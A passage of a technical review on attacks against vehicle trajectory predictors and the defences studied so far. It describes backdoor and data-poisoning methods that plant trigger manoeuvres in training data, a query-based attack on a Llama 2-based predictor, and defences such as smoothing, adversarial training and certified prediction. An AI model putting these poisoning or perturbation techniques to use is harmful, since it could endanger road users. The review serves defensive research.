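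UN Regulation 155 came five years later. A carmaker seeking approval for a new vehicle type must now assess every threat on the list, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test the protection. It also needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity during development, production and use. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the carmaker must report on new attacks at least once a year. Authorities check documents and test sample vehicles, and must refuse approval if the risk assessment or the testing is inadequate. The rules probably make a repeat of the Jeep attack harder, but they require "proportionate" protection, so a carmaker can comply without making a break-in impossible.

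UNECE also lists the extraction of proprietary software from a vehicle, and debugging ports and developer passwords that remain after development. These might let an attacker copy the predictor from his own car, so they also matter for attacks from outside the vehicle.

### Why not just apply the brakes?

An intruder with enough access to alter the predictor's input may also be able to interfere with the brakes, which is probably part of the reason for the "unrealistic" rating. The Jeep case supports this objection, since Miller and Valasek attacked the transmission and brakes directly. Such an attack requires neither a copy of the predictor nor suitable traffic nearby. The UN regulation lists malicious messages on the internal network and falsified brake settings as separate threats.

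The objection assumes that access to one part of a vehicle gives access to the rest. Gateways between networks exist to prevent this, so an intruder might reach the computer that handles the map or the object list but not the one that controls the brakes. Someone who has broken into only a map server can't send a brake command.

An intruder may also falsify a forecast to hide the attack. Carmakers have to provide for forensic analysis of attacks, and a brake command that the planner never issued could stand out in the records. If a false forecast causes the planner to issue the command, the incident looks like a software error. This would work less well if the vehicle also stored its raw sensor data, because investigators could then reconstruct where the other cars actually were.

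These are plausible reasons to falsify a forecast, but doing so doesn't always require an elaborate perturbation. In the planner test by Gibson and colleagues, setting the latest velocity to zero produced the same sudden stop as the computed map image and required no knowledge of the model. An intruder could also delete a car from the object list or add one. A small, computed change is worth the effort only if other software checks the values for plausibility, or if the intruder can alter only the map.

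### Manoeuvres planted in the training data

An attacker can also act while the carmaker is still training the predictor. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters part of the training data so that the model learns a false response to a particular input, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) altered examples in the nuScenes data used to train the predictor AutoBot. In each altered example, one car performs a trigger manoeuvre, and the researchers replaced the recorded future of another car, the target, with braking or a right turn. The attacker has no influence on the model or on how the carmaker trains it. Later, the attacker drives the trigger manoeuvre near the victim vehicle, which then predicts that the target will brake or turn right.

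The choice of trigger mattered greatly. A car at a set distance ahead of or behind the target made a poor trigger, because ordinary cars are often there. Braking at a random place near the target also worked badly. With 30% of the data altered, this trigger raised the error on ordinary scenes from 3.5 metres to more than 5, which a developer would notice. The predictor easily learned a trigger in which one car copies another's movements, but the attacker would need to control two cars.

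The most practical trigger combined braking with a set position. With 5% of the data altered, about 1,600 of some 32,000 examples, the trigger raised the average distance between the forecast and the target's true path from 3.5 to 6.7 metres when the planted response was braking, and to 4.6 metres when it was the right turn. On ordinary scenes, the error increased by less than 1 metre. The trigger worked even from behind the target, where a braking car should hardly affect how the target drives.

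Messaoud and colleagues report the distance between the forecasts and the planted path, not success rates, and they didn't connect the predictor to a planner. Even when they trained the predictor only on altered examples, its forecasts were on average more than 2 metres from the planted path. The attacker can thus choose the kind of manoeuvre but not the exact path.

They also tried several defences. Checking for off-road paths revealed the planted right turn, because altering a tenth of the data raised the share of such paths from 5% to 9%, but it didn't reveal the planted braking. Hiding three quarters of the other road users during training weakened the backdoor considerably when 10% of the data was altered, but much less at 30%. The most promising method was to group similar recorded futures and inspect a few from each group. Even with only 5% of the data altered, fewer than 200 inspections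 gave a 99% chance of seeing at least one planted path. This assumes that the inspector recognises a planted path on sight, which may be difficult when it shows a car braking normally.

### Hiding the trigger in the road layout

Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, try to make the altered training examples look natural. They first use a surrogate model to compute a misleading path for the car closest to the automated vehicle, and assign that car a false future, such as a turn towards the automated vehicle. They then bend the lanes in the training scene so that the false future follows the road and would look to an inspector like normal driving round a curve.

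The program chooses the bends by minimising

$$A = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{att}}}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}} \rVert\, \lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{att}} \rVert}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}$ determines how training on the altered scenes changes the model's parameters $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{att}}$ determines the change that would teach it the false response. When $A$ is close to zero, the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, so ordinary training on the bent roads also teaches the model to react to the trigger, even though the trigger doesn't appear openly in the data.

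When the attacker altered 5% of the training data, the attack succeeded in 74% to 93% of cases across six predictors and two datasets. The surrogate model always had a different design from the victim's predictor, so the attacker needed the training data but no knowledge of the victim's model. When the attacker had access to half of the training data, the success rate against the predictor HiVT was 86%, compared with 91% with full access.

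An attempt counted as a success if the altered predictor's error was more than 1 metre larger than that of a predictor trained on clean data. This comparison sensibly excludes the error that the unusual driving would have caused anyway. However, an attempt could succeed without the forecast showing the manoeuvre the attacker intended, and 1 metre is a low threshold for the end of a six-second forecast. The attack was easier to notice in some predictors than in others. On ordinary scenes, HiVT's ADE rose only from 0.66 to 0.75 metres, but TNT's rose from 0.95 to 2.09 metres in one combination.

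For all four predictors tested, the success rates for two, three and four attacking cars are the same, to two decimal places, as those for altering 10%, 20% and 50% of the data. These were separate experiments, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error. The main results don't depend on these figures.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested a defence that limits unusually large training gradients and adds noise to them. It offered little protection, lowering the attack's success rate from 91% to 89% for HiVT and from 79% to 74% for another predictor.

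### What the planter needs

Neither attack requires write access to the victim vehicle, because the attacker changes the carmaker's data and the carmaker installs the result. An employee, a company that labels recordings or the publisher of a public dataset might be able to do this. In principle, two drivers could also stage the trigger and the response in front of a carmaker's recording vehicles, without breaking into anything. However, the staged scenes would have to make up several per cent of the training data, which is hardly feasible with a large fleet.

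The two studies' triggers differ in how hard they are to perform on the road. Most drivers can brake at a set distance, and doing so needs no computation on the day. The trigger with disguised lanes is a computed path, so the attacker must steer precisely, as in the driving attacks. Both teams tested their triggers only on recordings.

The UN regulation lists threats to servers, updates and vehicle data, but doesn't mention training data. Its entries on compromised parts and on software altered before an update could be read to cover a predictor with a backdoor, but a carmaker that follows the list item by item might not think to inspect its training recordings.

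Later studies apply the idea to models that take sensor input. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a world model, which generates the next camera frames from the latest ones. The attacker inserts an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames of a training clip but leaves the later frames unchanged, without the rider, so the model learns that such a rider vanishes. This is more dangerous than a planted braking manoeuvre, because a planner that relies on the generated frames may not slow down. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger for an end-to-end driving model is a pattern of coordinated movement by several vehicles. According to the study, simply training on such patterns also makes the model react to ordinary traffic that resembles them.

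### Predictors built on language models

Some recent predictors are language models that receive the traffic scene as text. In *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, Wang and Liu (2025) tested a version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that they had trained further on recordings from German motorways. The text describes a vehicle's recent movements and the speeds and distances of its nearest neighbours. From this, the model predicts the vehicle's positions over the next four seconds and whether it will change lane.

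The attacker may change a single number about one neighbour by up to 10%. To find the best number and the best change, the program uses differential evolution, a search method that needs only the model's answers. It keeps a small group of candidates and creates new ones by adding half the difference between two of them to a third:

$$v = x_1 + 0.5\,(x_2 - x_3).$$

A new candidate replaces an old one if it causes a larger error. With five candidates and about ten rounds, the attack needs about 50 queries, compared with about 1,000 for the first driving attack.

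Wang and Liu measured the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight than ADE does. On 1,000 test scenes, the error after four seconds rose from 0.70 to 0.90 metres, an increase of 29% (one sentence of the paper gives 19% by mistake). The score for lane-change forecasts, which combines missed and false predictions, fell from 92 to 81 out of 100. An extra 0.2 metres of error would rarely affect a planner, but a wrongly predicted lane change could. Random changes of the same size did no harm, so the effect depends on choosing the right number to change. The program often picked the speeds of the vehicles ahead.

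| Version of the model | Error at 4 s, before → after (m) | Lane-change score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 0.70 → 0.90 | 92 → 81 |
| 13 billion, shorter training | 0.71 → 0.75 | 90 → 84 |
| 13 billion, with written reasoning | 0.69 → 0.77 | 95 → 88 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.88 → 0.89 | 87 → 80 |

The smaller model seems more robust only because it was less accurate without an attack. Under attack, the two sizes performed almost equally. Lane-change forecasts were most accurate, both with and without an attack, when the model wrote out its reasoning first, but this takes more computation, which matters in a moving car. Small differences in the table mean little, because even the random changes reduced the four-second error by 0.04 metres.

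Wang and Liu suggest that an attacker could query the model in another vehicle that runs the same software, or build a surrogate from its outputs. They suggest delivering the attack through false radio messages or sensor interference, but in their experiment they edited the number in the text directly. A vehicle's tracker derives a neighbour's speed and position from the same measurements, so misleading the sensors would usually change both. Changing only one number would require write access or a receiver that accepts the attacker's radio message as it stands.

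## Defences and how far they have been tested

A vehicle's software can deal with a misleading state history by using a predictor that reacts less to small changes in the history, or by checking whether the history is true. Most work on defending predictors takes the first approach, starting in 2022 with the team that published the driving attack.

### Smoothing the path

Zhang, Hu and colleagues noticed that their computed paths changed acceleration unusually often. One of their defences therefore replaces each past position with the mean of three neighbouring positions:

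$$s'_i = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(s_{i-1} + s_i + s_{i+1}).$$

They smoothed both the training recordings and the histories later fed to the predictor. They also tried data augmentation, adding random perturbations to half of the training paths so that the predictor also trains on uneven driving. The table gives the average changes on ApolloScape.

| Defence | Error under attack | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
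| Augmentation and smoothing, both from training onwards | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every path, without retraining | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only suspicious paths, without retraining | −12% | +6% |

The study's introduction gives the first figure as 28%. With either figure, most of the attack's effect remains. The three predictors' ADE on ApolloScape averaged about 6.6 metres under attack, so a 26% cut would leave about 4.9 metres, compared with 1.9 metres without an attack.

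The test was demanding because the attacker knew the defence and included the smoothing when computing each path. The detector for suspicious paths is less convincing. It flags a path if the acceleration varies too much, and it caught 88% of the attacker's paths but also flagged 27% of the normal ones. At that rate, it would flag two or three of every ten ordinary cars in view. Later attacks such as *SA-Attack* produce smoother driving, which this detector would probably catch less often.

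In the fake lane change, the defences lowered the mean deviation to the left from 1.27 to 0.91 metres and the required deceleration from 12 to 6 m/s², which is still hard braking. Smoothing also helped against the fake braking manoeuvre, which relies on small variations in speed. It failed against the hidden lane change because that path was already smooth.

### Why smoothing can delay the response to a real swerve

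To correct a position, the smoothing formula requires the next one, which doesn't exist yet for the latest position. The software must either wait for the next position or average only the positions it already has.

Suppose the defence averages the latest three positions, which arrive every half second, and the predictor is the constant-velocity model. In one case, a car begins to drift left by 0.3 metres per step, and in the other, a single position is wrong by 0.3 metres. The table shows how many metres to the left the model places the car three seconds ahead.

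| Frame | Real drift, no smoothing | Real drift, smoothed | One false position, no smoothing | One false position, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0 | −0.6 |

The two histories are identical in the first frame, so no filter that uses only the history can weaken the false forecast without also weakening the true one. The lane marking is 1.85 metres from the middle of the lane. Without smoothing, the model immediately places the drifting car in the next lane. Smoothing delays this by one second, during which the victim vehicle travels 14 metres at 50 km/h.

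At ten positions per second, the same filter would cause a delay of only 0.2 seconds, but it would also remove less of a false movement that lasts several frames. A network trained on smoothed paths may learn to make up for part of the delay. The 11% rise in ordinary error is an average over all kinds of driving, and sudden swerves are rare, so it doesn't measure how the delay affects predictions during a swerve.

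### Training on attacked histories

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the predictor during training and teaches it to give the right forecast anyway. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had decided against it because it is expensive and may protect only against the attacker's goals used in training. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, tried it later the same year. In its basic form, the method solves

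$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,Y\big),$$

where $X$ is the recorded history, $Y$ the path that followed, $\delta$ the perturbation, $\epsilon$ its limit and $L$ the training loss.

Training on attacks raises two problems for predictors that draw random samples to produce several candidate paths. The randomness obscures the direction in which the attack should change the history, so the team fixed the random part at its mean while computing the attack. Training on heavily perturbed input can also teach a network to ignore that input. The team showed this with a simpler network that completes images of handwritten digits from one quarter of each image. After training on attacked quarters, it drew much the same digits whatever it was given. To prevent this in the predictor, the team mixed unaltered histories into the training data and penalised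 differences between the network's internal representations of the original and the attacked history.

The team tested the result on nuScenes. The table gives AgentFormer's average displacement error (ADE) in metres with shifts of at most 0.5 metres, based on the best of five candidate paths.

| Training | No attack | The team's own attack | The first driving attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 5.09 | 2.62 |
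| Augmentation and smoothing | 2.17 | 4.14 | 2.72 |
| Adversarial training | 1.91 | 2.73 | 2.14 |

In the headline result, the defence lowered error under attack by 46% and raised error without an attack by 3%, but this was measured against the team's own attack. That attack limits how far each position may shift but not how the car moves, so a real car probably could not drive many of its paths. Against the first driving attack, which does limit the car's motion, the improvement was 18%. The older defence did not help AgentFormer against that attack.

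Cao, Xu and colleagues used a simple planner and shifts of up to 1 metre, and counted ten collisions under attack with the ordinary predictor and none with the adversarially retrained one. Adversarial training doesn't depend on secrecy, and the attack in these tests appears to use the retrained predictor's own parameters. However, the predictor was tested against the same kind of attack it was trained on.

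Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, tested whether adversarial training protects a predictor against kinds of attack it was not trained on. Their predictor also learns to classify the manoeuvre (straight on, left or right) and to estimate the time gap to the car ahead. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Training against lengthwise attacks reduced the lengthwise error under attack from 3.78 to 1.30 metres, while training only against sideways attacks reduced it to 2.52 metres, about half the improvement.

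The defence reduced prediction errors under attack by 32% to 73% across three datasets, but it made predictions less accurate when there was no attack. Average displacement error without an attack rose from 1.43 to 1.75 metres on Argoverse 1 and by about half, from 0.79 to 1.20 metres, on Argoverse 2.

Adversarial training may also slow the response to real manoeuvres. The developer trains the predictor on histories with a small drift, paired with futures in which the car goes on as before. A real lane change starts with a drift of the same size, so the predictor may learn to predict a lane change only when the evidence is stronger. Both teams report average errors on ordinary driving, which would hardly show such a delay.

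### Randomized smoothing in 2026

Randomized smoothing doesn't average neighbouring positions. It makes many copies of the whole history, adds different random noise to each, runs the predictor on every copy and averages the forecasts:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

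Here $f$ is the original predictor, $x$ the history and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise. A perturbation tuned to one exact history should lose much of its effect when the predictor also processes many slightly different ones. This defence doesn't require retraining the predictor.

Randomized smoothing doesn't change the constant-velocity model's forecast. That forecast is a weighted sum of two positions, so noise with a mean of zero cancels out, and a 0.3-metre error in the latest position still moves the forecast by 2.1 metres. For the same reason, smoothing doesn't delay the model's response to a real swerve. It can therefore remove a network's erratic reactions to small changes, but not the false speed that a shifted position implies.

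*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) tested the method on the neural predictors Trajectron++ and ADAPT, using 20 noisy copies per forecast. The team added noise either to the positions or to the acceleration and steering, from which a motion model computed a drivable path. The data were left turns from a driving simulator (L-GAP) and recordings of German roundabouts (rounD). The attack was the drivable, white-box attack by Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, with shifts of up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre.

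The table shows the ADE in metres before and after smoothing, for the one setting per predictor that the study highlights as helping on both datasets. Both settings use a $\sigma$ of 0.25 metres or its equivalent, and neither involves retraining.

| Predictor and data | Noise added to | No attack | Shifts up to 0.5 m | Shifts up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, simulator | positions | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.84 → 0.83 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
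| Trajectron++, roundabouts | positions | 0.12 → 0.34 | 5.56 → 1.61 | 6.34 → 2.71 |
| ADAPT, simulator | acceleration and steering | 1.17 → 1.16 | 2.26 → 1.56 | 2.95 → 1.43 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | acceleration and steering | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.65 → 0.55 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

The benefit ranges from almost nothing to a 71% reduction. The study says the method doesn't compromise ordinary accuracy, but the ordinary error of Trajectron++ on roundabouts nearly tripled, and no setting brought it below 0.30 metres. An extra 0.2 metres may matter little to a planner, and the reduction in error under attack is far larger. When the team also trained Trajectron++ with noise on acceleration and steering, its error under the 0.5-metre attack fell to 0.54 metres, and its ordinary error was 0.38 metres.

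Poorly chosen noise can do more harm than the attack. Strong position noise raised ADAPT's ordinary error in the simulator from 1.17 to 6.58 metres. On roundabouts, position noise of any tested strength made ADAPT less accurate under attack than it was with no defence. A carmaker would have to find suitable settings for its own predictor and traffic.

The study doesn't specify whether the attacker knew about the smoothing, but the attacks were probably computed against the original predictor. In the simulator test with strong position noise, ADAPT's error fell from 6.58 metres without an attack to 5.72 under the strongest one. An attacker who computed the path against the smoothed predictor could have kept the error at 6.58 metres by leaving the path unaltered. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could average over many noisy copies when computing the path, and the gains in the table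 may shrink as a result.

Averaging can also produce a path that nobody would drive. If the model predicts a left turn for half of the noisy copies and driving straight on for the other half, the mean path runs between the two.

### Certified prediction

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a stronger attack. Certified prediction instead provides a proven limit on how far the forecast can move when the history changes by less than a stated amount, whatever the attacker knows.

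Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, did this for pedestrians. They also run the predictor on noisy copies, but take the median $\tilde f$ of the forecasts instead of the mean. With $q_p$ for the value below which a share $p$ of the forecasts lies, and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, each forecast coordinate satisfies

$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X) \;\le\; \tilde f(X+r) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X) \quad \text{for every } \lVert r\rVert_2 \le R.$$

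If $\sigma$ is twice $R$, for example, the bounds are the 31st and 69th percentiles of the noisy forecasts.

The team set $R$ to 0.1 metres, which limits the total change to the history, calculated as the square root of the summed squares of the shifts. One position may move by 10 centimetres if the others stay fixed, but if all nine move equally, each may move by only 3.3 centimetres. The driving attacks shift positions by 20 centimetres to 1 metre, so the guarantee wouldn't cover them even if it applied to cars.

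The bounds are wide even within that small radius. For the predictor EqMotion, the ordinary error 4.8 seconds ahead, at the last step, rose only from 1.12 to 1.14 metres, but the certified worst case was 2.07 metres. In 57% of cases, another pedestrian was inside the certified area around the forecast, so a planner that avoided the whole area would often have no clear path in a crowd. Bahari and colleagues also attacked the smoothed predictor, and in the example they show, the forecast stayed within its bounds.

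The published procedure estimates the percentiles from 100 noisy copies without allowing for sampling error, so the computed bounds are slightly less certain than the formula implies. The team narrows the bounds by first filtering noise out of the history, which may bring back the delay that path smoothing causes.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, instead fix an acceptable error and calculate how large a change the predictor can tolerate:

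$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}),$$

where $\underline{p}$ is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies whose forecasts are acceptable. It does allow for sampling error. The guarantee is that for any change smaller than $R$, at least half of the noisy copies still give acceptable forecasts. The team can apply it to all of a predictor's candidate paths, whereas Bahari and colleagues certify only the candidate closest to the true path when there are several.

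For one pedestrian in one frame, *TrajRS* certified a radius of 0.73 metres for Trajectron++, counting an average error of up to 2 metres as acceptable. Two metres could separate a person on the pavement from one in the road. At that tolerance, the method could give no guarantee for AgentFormer. The calculation also needs the path the pedestrian later took, so a developer can use it to test a predictor on recordings, but a vehicle can't use it while driving.

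### Checking whether the history is true

All of these defences accept the history they receive. A separate check can compare that history with other evidence, such as data from a second sensor. Radar measures speed mainly towards or away from the sensor, so it might miss a false sideways drift.

Such a check does not help against a driving attack, because the car really is where every sensor places it. A less sensitive predictor offers little protection when a hijacked track has a lasting false speed. The table shows what each approach could do against each route. Most of its entries are inferred, because the defence studies above altered histories directly and tested few of these routes.

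| Route of attack | Less sensitive predictor | Check on the history |
|---|---|---|
| Car driven along a computed path | Reduces the error, but less reliably if the path is smooth | No help, because the history is true |
| Objects, patches or laser pulses | May help against small, irregular shifts | Helps if another sensor is unaffected |
| Hijacked track with a lasting false speed | Little help | Helps if another sensor contradicts the motion |
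| False radio messages | Little help against a steady false drift | Message checks help if an honest sensor has a clear view |
| Altered map | No help from noise added only to histories | No help, because the history is true |
| Backdoor in the predictor | Doubtful, because the response is learned | No help; the developer must inspect the training data |
| Write access to the predictor's input | May help against small changes | Helps only if the intruder can't alter the check or its data |

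Sensor comparison and randomized smoothing could complement each other. A comparison between sensors has to tolerate ordinary disagreement, and an attacker can hide a shift of up to half a metre within that tolerance. The 2026 evaluation of randomized smoothing covers shifts of this size, but only for paths a car could drive, and it did not include a sensor check before the predictor.
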